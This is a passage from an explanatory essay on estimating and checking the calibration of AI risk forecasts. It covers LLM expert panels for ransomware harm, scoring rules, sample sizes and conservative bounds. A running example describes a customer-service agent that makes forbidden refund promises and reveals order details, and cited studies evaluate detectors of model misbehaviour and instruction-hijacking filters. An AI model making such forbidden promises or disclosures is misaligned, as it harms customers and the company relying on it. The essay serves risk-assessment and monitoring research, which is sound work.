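Predicting a benchmark score is easier than estimating harm. The score has to lie between 0 and 100%, and the panel can compare the hidden agent with similar agents whose scores it has seen. On CyberGym, the panel's prediction was furthest from the result when the hidden agent had outperformed every agent shown to the panel. Estimating future harm usually requires this kind of extrapolation.

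Lorenz and Fritz also repeated the ransomware study with their own panels. The estimates of probabilities were again close to the human experts', but the counts were not. For the most capable AI, the middle estimates were:

| | Baseline without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
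| Attempts per year (product) | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

The choice of language model alone changes the estimated number of attacks by a factor of 19. Both models mentioned the same obstacles, such as law enforcement and a limited market for ransomware, so their written reasons do not explain the gap. An analyst also cannot apply a single correction for bias, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated lower quantities than the human experts in the original study, while Claude Opus 4.1 estimated higher ones here.

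The pattern was similar when they repeated a study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. For 2050 under strong warming, both models' middle estimate was about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human experts' estimate of 120.

Lorenz and Fritz call accuracy on known quantities a necessary condition. A panel that failed the benchmark test would be hard to trust with anything else, but passing is only weak evidence that it can estimate the number of future criminals. Agreement with human experts is also limited evidence, because nobody knows whether the experts are right. In an earlier study of malware development, which Lorenz and Fritz repeated, two human panels differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points.

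### Whether five personas give five opinions

Panel members drawn from one language model can share mistakes, just as graders can. In the ransomware study, different personas on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points in the first round, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the panel members saw a summary of one another's answers, the personas differed by only 0.5 points, but the two models still differed by 4.4. The narrow spread within a panel therefore makes its estimate look more certain than it is. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty from the first round and from the disagreement between models.

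Varying the personas also had little effect. In the malware study, replacing the five specialists with five copies of one general forecaster changed the average estimates by 2 to 3 points.

Using two models does not guarantee independence either. The worksheet for the ransomware study listed an average ransom of $550,000 among victims who pay and a payment rate of 30%. It was unclear whether the panel should start from the average among victims who pay or the average among all victims. On both models, four of the five personas started from 30% of $550,000, or $165,000, while the human experts used $550,000. If a simulation then multiplied the $165,000 by the payment rate, it would count that rate twice and estimate ransoms at less than a third of their true size.

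Discussion made this worse, because the one Claude persona that had started from $550,000 cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 after learning that it was an outlier. Lorenz and Fritz found the cause by reading the models' reasoning. After they reworded the question and reran the panels, all ten personas started close to $550,000. This supports their argument that a panel of language models is easier to inspect and correct than a human one. It also shows that the personas' answers can all depend on the same reading of a worksheet.

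### The case for publishing the numbers

The main argument for publishing numerical estimates of harm is that other people can find the mistakes in them. Murray and colleagues hope that experts will use their figures to pinpoint where they disagree. Two experts who both call a risk "significant" may have very different risks in mind, but they can see the disagreement if one estimates 30 criminal groups and the other 175. Researchers can also update a single input when new evidence appears, without doing a new study.

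People can also notice when a numerical estimate is wrong. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and no rise appears, the modelers have to review it. Regulators can set limits on an estimated risk, as they do in aviation.

*Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites the first large American study of reactor accident probabilities to argue that even imperfect numbers made nuclear safety claims open to audit, because reviewers could challenge each data source and assumption. When the study began, one adviser asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Critics attacked the resulting 1975 report, and the nuclear regulator partly rejected its findings in 1979.

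### The case against

One objection is false precision, since a figure such as $103 million looks like a measurement and readers may remember it without its range. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), which proposes Bayesian networks for deciding how much risk is acceptable, argues that giving each quantity a distribution prevents the overconfidence of single numbers. It also describes its ranges as structured expert judgements rather than calibrated frequencies. Distributions only partly answer the objection, because a range can be overconfident too, as the language models' ranges were. Another option, which Murray and colleagues attribute to Wisakanto and colleagues, is to report only broad bands that each span an order of magnitude or more.

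A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* doubts that splitting a risk into steps helps, and suspects that asking experts directly about the annual harm would work better. Each extra step can add an error, and the errors multiply. The reply is that a direct estimate doesn't show why experts disagree. But a calculation that is easy to inspect can still be less accurate, and the cyber study did not compare the two approaches.

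There may be no outcomes to check the estimates against, and this is the hardest objection to answer. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists and 22 general forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people. The median specialist put it at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if language models reached certain capabilities, such as matching a leading team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97% at the lower rate and 86% at the higher one, so a decade of observation would barely help to choose between them.

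Estimates of harm from cybercrime are easier to check because cybercrime happens constantly. Murray and colleagues checked part of their baseline, in which ten ransomware groups would collect about $20 million a year in ransoms. Scaling this up to the estimated 3,000 people in the ransomware business gives $600 million a year. That is reasonably close to the $813 million in worldwide payments that the company Chainalysis reported for 2024. The comparison supports the baseline but not the estimated effect of AI.

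Researchers could check that effect by measuring some of the steps. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* suggests looking for AI-generated code in malware and tracking how criminals discuss AI tools. Murray and colleagues would ideally use experiments that compare attackers' success with and without AI, but these are expensive, and nobody can run a realistic one with state spies.

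Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions and consider them more useful for setting priorities. This is reasonable because some comparisons do not depend on the uncertain inputs. If the refund company adds a check that halves the chance of a fraudster passing as a customer, the expected loss from parcel fraud halves whether it was $5,400 or $12,600. But to decide whether the check is worth $4,000 a year, the company needs to know which figure is closer to the truth, because the check would save $2,700 in one case and $6,300 in the other.

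## Checking whether risk estimates are calibrated

After a year with the new agent, the refund company will know how much it lost to parcel fraud and can compare the loss with its two estimates, $5,400 and $12,600. That comparison might expose a very bad estimate, but it can't show whether the company's estimates are calibrated. To check calibration, the company needs many forecasts with known outcomes, and it must not be able to change the forecasts or the outcomes afterwards.

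### Recording the forecast first

Before each release, the company should write down the exact event it is forecasting, the probability it assigns, and the grader it will use to judge whether the event happened. For example, it could record a 16% chance that the agent will make more than 2,800 forbidden promises in January, with the number of promises estimated by running a named version of the grader on a random sample of conversations. Otherwise someone could decide in February whether to count a promise that the agent withdrew two messages later. Srivastava and Sah also want organisations to fix in advance how confident they must be before they act.

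Once the outcomes are known, the company scores its forecasts against a naive baseline, such as no change from the previous version. It then reports every forecast, including the misses. It also needs to report the outcomes honestly. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a study of nuclear accidents, cites the chairman of the World Association of Nuclear Operators as saying that the industry was overconfident about risk and that reports often understated how severe accidents were.

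### Reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram groups forecasts by their stated probability and plots each group's average forecast against how often the event happened. If the forecasts are calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) reproduces an early example, a table from 1920 that sorts 123 rain forecasts into ten groups.

Suppose the company forecasts whether each of ten kinds of failure will exceed its monthly limit, and does so for 20 releases:

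| Forecast | Number of forecasts | Expected events | Actual events | Actual frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100 | 2 | 5 | 5% |
| 10% | 60 | 6 | 9 | 15% |
| 50% | 40 | 20 | 20 | 50% |

The average calibration error weights each group's gap by its size:

(100 × 3 + 60 × 5 + 40 × 0) / 200 = 3 percentage points.

*Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) warns that this figure depends on the number and width of the groups. It is also noisy. Even if the 2% estimate were right and the outcomes were independent, 100 cases would produce five or more events about 5% of the time.

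The Brier score for these forecasts is 0.113. Always forecasting the overall rate of 17% would have scored 0.141, so the company's forecasts cut the error by 20%. That baseline is demanding because it uses a rate nobody knew beforehand.

Weather forecasters have far more outcomes to work with. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) checked almost 13 million rain forecasts against measurements at 734 American stations over two years. In the cooler half of the year, the National Weather Service's forecasts for the next day averaged 20.1%, and it rained 21.8% of the time. Its forecasts for three days ahead averaged only 16.8%. Part of that gap may exist because the service usually didn't display a 10% chance of rain and the researchers counted missing forecasts as 0%.

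People can also use a diagram based on enough outcomes to correct a forecast. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) describes an automated weather forecast whose probabilities were too low. Someone who wanted to act on a 40% chance had to act when the forecast showed about 23%.

### Scoring forecasts of rare failures

The Brier score hardly separates a forecast of 0.01% from one of 1% when nothing happens. The log score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, separates them much better when a failure does happen. Lower is better for both:

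| Forecast | Brier, no failure | Brier, failure | Log, no failure | Log, failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.00000001 | 0.9998 | 0.0001 | 9.21 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.0101 | 4.61 |

If the true probability is 1%, a forecast of 0.01% has an average Brier score only 1% worse than the correct forecast's, but an average log score 65% worse.

Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) point out in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* that if an earthquake has a 0.1% chance, the Brier score on average favours a forecast of zero over any forecast above 0.2%. The log score gives a forecast of zero an infinite penalty if the earthquake happens. The true probability gets the best average result under both scores, so *The problem with the Brier score* goes too far in concluding that the Brier score can't be trusted to choose between forecasts. A single event can also dominate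 the log score. If the grader wrongly flags one conversation that had a forecast of one in a billion, the penalty is 20.7, as much as the total for about 2,000 forecasts of 1% where nothing happened. The company could report both scores and have someone read the transcript behind every large penalty.

Some scores are unsuitable because they can favour a wrong forecast over the correct one. Earthquake researchers have used one that treats forecasts as bets against one another. Serafini and colleagues used it to compare forecasts of 0.1% and 0.033% over 10,000 places, scoring each against a reference forecast of 0.5%. When the true probability was 0.1%, the score had a 33% chance of clearly favouring the 0.033% forecast and less than a 0.01% chance of clearly favouring the correct one.

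### How many outcomes are enough

Suppose the company makes 20 independent forecasts of 1% and none of the events happens. The probability of this is 0.99^20, or 82%, if the forecasts are right, and 0.95^20, or 36%, if the true rate is 5%. Someone who began with even odds between the two rates should now give the 1% rate only a 70% chance. More forecasts separate the two cases:

| Independent forecasts of 1% | Chance of no event if the true rate is 1% | Chance of no event if it is 5% |
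|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 36% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.6% |
| 300 | 5% | 0.00002% |

With 300 forecasts, the company should expect 3 events in the first case and 15 in the second. If it treats eight or more events as a sign of the higher rate, it will be wrong less than 2% of the time in either case.

Smaller errors take more forecasts to detect. The company would need about 130 forecasts of 10% to tell whether the true rate was 10% or 20%, with a 5% chance of error each way. To detect the same doubling, it would need about 1,600 forecasts of 1% or 160,000 of 0.01%. Using a different scoring rule doesn't remove this limit. In the earthquake comparison, the 0.1% forecast had clearly better Brier and log scores only after more than 12 events, and if that forecast was right, the chance of seeing that many events was about one in five.

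The company can check its intervals by counting how many contain the rate it later measures. If it gives a 90% interval for each of 20 releases, about 18 should contain the measured rate. If only 15 do, the intervals are probably too narrow, because calibrated intervals would miss five or more times only 4% of the time. The company should also report how wide its intervals are, because an interval from 0 to 100% always contains the rate.

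Banking regulators use a similar count. Banks state a daily loss that they expect to exceed on 1% of trading days. Under the rules published by the Swiss State Secretariat for International Finance (SIF), a bank's model is in the green zone if losses exceed the stated amount on up to four days in 250, the amber zone for five to nine days, and the red zone for ten or more. If the days are independent, an accurate model has an 11% chance of falling outside the green zone, and a model whose stated loss is exceeded on 3% of days has a 13% chance of falling inside it.

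### Many conversations, one release

These numbers assume independent outcomes, but forecasts for the same release share the same tests, graders and simulated tools. If the errors in 20 forecasts for one release have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect gives

20 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) = 1.9,

so the 20 forecasts provide about as much evidence as two independent ones. OpenAI's five worst forecasts for GPT-5.4 were all too low, as one would expect from a shared error.

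A company can measure the failure rate of a new release precisely from a million conversations, but this gives it the error of only one forecast. A company with monthly releases would need 25 years to collect 300 such errors. Twenty-five companies could collect them in a year, but if their agents used the same model, many of the errors would be correlated.

Weather data have this problem too, because one storm can bring rain to many stations. In *Six-hourly Probabilistic Precipitation Forecasts Created from Hourly Probabilities*, Hamill (2026) took at most two training points from any area about 64 kilometres across in each forecast run. He also left two days between each month's training and test periods, so that one weather system couldn't affect both.

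### Errors in the cases that trigger action

Good average calibration can hide errors in the few cases that lead to a decision. Suppose the refund company uses a model to estimate the probability that each refund is forbidden, and automatically pays those below 2%. The model correctly estimates 20% for 9,000 refunds, but estimates 1% for another 1,000, of which 5% are forbidden. The average calibration error is only 0.4 percentage points, but the company automatically pays 50 forbidden refunds when it expects to pay 10.

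Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, prove that the average error can be tiny while this kind of overconfidence is as large as one likes. Their alternative divides each failure by the probability the model gave it and averages over all cases. The result should be about 1. For the refunds it is

(1,800/0.2 + 50/0.01) / 10,000 = 1.4,

which is 11 standard errors too high if the cases are independent.

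A model can also rank cases well but give probabilities that don't suit a fixed threshold. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Jev, a model trained to answer questions with calibrated probabilities, detects ten kinds of misbehaviour by language models. Jev usually ranked bad responses above good ones, but its calibration error on the typical benchmark was 16.8 percentage points. The benchmarks were small, so even a calibrated detector would have shown an error of about 7 points by chance. Jev's average probability didn't match how common the misbehaviour was in each benchmark, so a threshold that works for one kind of failure may not work for another.

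The direct check is to count failures among the cases a decision rule lets through. Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, did this on six datasets, including harmful messages and attempts to hijack a model's instructions. They let through every input whose stated probability of harm was below a set limit. If the probabilities were calibrated, the actual rate of harm among those inputs would stay within the limit. It exceeded the limit in 42% of the settings they could check, and in 68% of those with a 5% limit.

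Average calibration was also a poor guide to which model was useful. On a task of discarding irrelevant documents, one model had a calibration error of 5 points and a further-trained version had 16. At most 15% of the discarded documents could be relevant, and only the further-trained version had a threshold that passed a statistical test of this limit. It removed half the irrelevant documents because it was better at telling them from relevant ones.

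### Risks whose calibration nobody can check

The company can check its forecasts of forbidden promises because such promises are frequent, it logs every conversation, and a grader can apply the refund rule. Other risks lack one of these features.

Catastrophes are usually too rare to show whether estimates of their risk are calibrated. Nuclear engineers estimate how often a reactor core will be damaged by multiplying the probabilities along possible chains of failures. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, compared such estimates with 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years of operation. The high end of the estimates implied about one core-damage event over that period, but there were three, or five if each damaged reactor at Fukushima is counted separately.

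With 1 to 1.5 events expected, three or more would occur by chance 8% to 19% of the time. The result is worrying but doesn't prove the estimates wrong. The evidence on large releases of radiation looks stronger, because about 0.1 were expected and at least two occurred. But the estimates were for light-water reactors, and Chernobyl had a different design. Sornette and colleagues caution against drawing broad conclusions from so few events.

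Undetected failures also make calibration harder to check. If the agent makes forbidden promises in 2% of conversations and the grader catches half of them, a forecast of 1% will appear exactly right.

Acting on a forecast can also prevent the harm it predicts. Suppose the company gives a release a 60% chance of exceeding its limit and therefore blocks forbidden refunds in the payment system. If losses then stay low, the original forecast may still have been correct. Counting it as a miss would penalise a useful warning, but leaving out all such forecasts would remove many of the highest ones from the record. The company can make separate forecasts with and without the block, but it can check only the one for the action it took. It could test the forecast without the block by switching the block off for a random 1% of conversations. That may be acceptable when the block prevents small refunds,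 but not when it prevents the system from giving instructions for making a weapon.

### Substitutes for a direct check

Forecasters can test their methods on milder events. Sornette and colleagues examined 99 nuclear incidents and accidents that killed someone or cost at least $50,000. Events costing more than a billion dollars were about 100 times as frequent as risk estimates from the 1970s implied. Including the smaller events helped to reveal an error that three core-damage accidents alone could not establish. This approach assumes that severe accidents follow the same statistical pattern as milder ones, and it combines different types of nuclear facility.

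Good forecasts of ordinary events don't show whose forecasts of catastrophe to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and experienced forecasters answered questions about threats to humanity. On the 38 questions with known answers, participants' accuracy barely correlated with their views on long-term risks. The groups also differed little in accuracy. Individual forecasters didn't beat a rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen.

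Developers can check their estimates against held-out results from earlier systems without waiting for the next release. But if those systems couldn't cause a catastrophe, their results contain no examples of one.

Another option is to check each part of a risk model separately. The refund company can measure how often its agent reveals order details and how often a fraudster with those details passes the identity check. But the combined estimate can be wrong even if each part is accurate. When Hamill combined hourly rain forecasts as if the hours were independent, six-hour forecasts of 90% came true only about 77% of the time. A model that learned how the hours were related raised that to about 90%. For parcel fraud, the company would also have to check whether fraudsters who succeed at one step are more likely to succeed at the next.

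### Conservative bounds and calibrated probabilities

When none of these checks is good enough, an assessor can give a deliberately pessimistic bound. A correct upper bound can be far above the true failure rate, so it may be badly calibrated if used as a probability. Suppose 100 systems each have a true failure rate of 0.1% and each has passed 300 independent tests. The rule of three gives every system an upper bound of 1%. All 100 bounds are correct, but anyone who used them as probabilities would overestimate the failure rate tenfold.

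Upper bounds are also a poor way to rank risks. If the company finds 50 forbidden promises in 10,000 independent test conversations, the 95% upper bound on that rate is about 0.6%. If it runs only 100 tests for disclosed addresses and finds none, the bound is 3%. The second bound is higher because the company has tested less, and disclosures may be much rarer than forbidden promises. Multiplying bounds overstates the risk even more. If three steps each have a 10% probability and a 20% bound, their combined probability is 0.1%, but the product of their bounds is 0.8%.

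A decision-maker with a trustworthy probability of failure can already account for the severity of the harm. If releasing an update would earn $10,000 and a failure would cost $1 million, the company should release it only if the probability of failure is below 1%. Using a pessimistic bound instead of the probability would count the severity twice.

The bound is the better choice when nobody can check the probability, underestimating the risk would do much more harm than overestimating it, and there is a safe alternative. Suppose the company's best estimate of the failure probability is 0.2%, but the true probability could easily be ten times higher. At that higher probability, the expected loss would be $20,000 instead of $2,000, so giving up $10,000 by delaying the update may be reasonable.

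Messoudi and Mansar also tried a method that accepts a threshold only if the data show, with 90% confidence, that the failure rate is within the limit. The failure rate exceeded the limit in only 7.8% of the settings they could check, but the method found no acceptable threshold in 129 of 282 settings. For a 5% limit, it needs at least 45 examples below the threshold, even if none of them are failures. The guarantee holds only if the examples are independent and come from the same mix of cases as later use.
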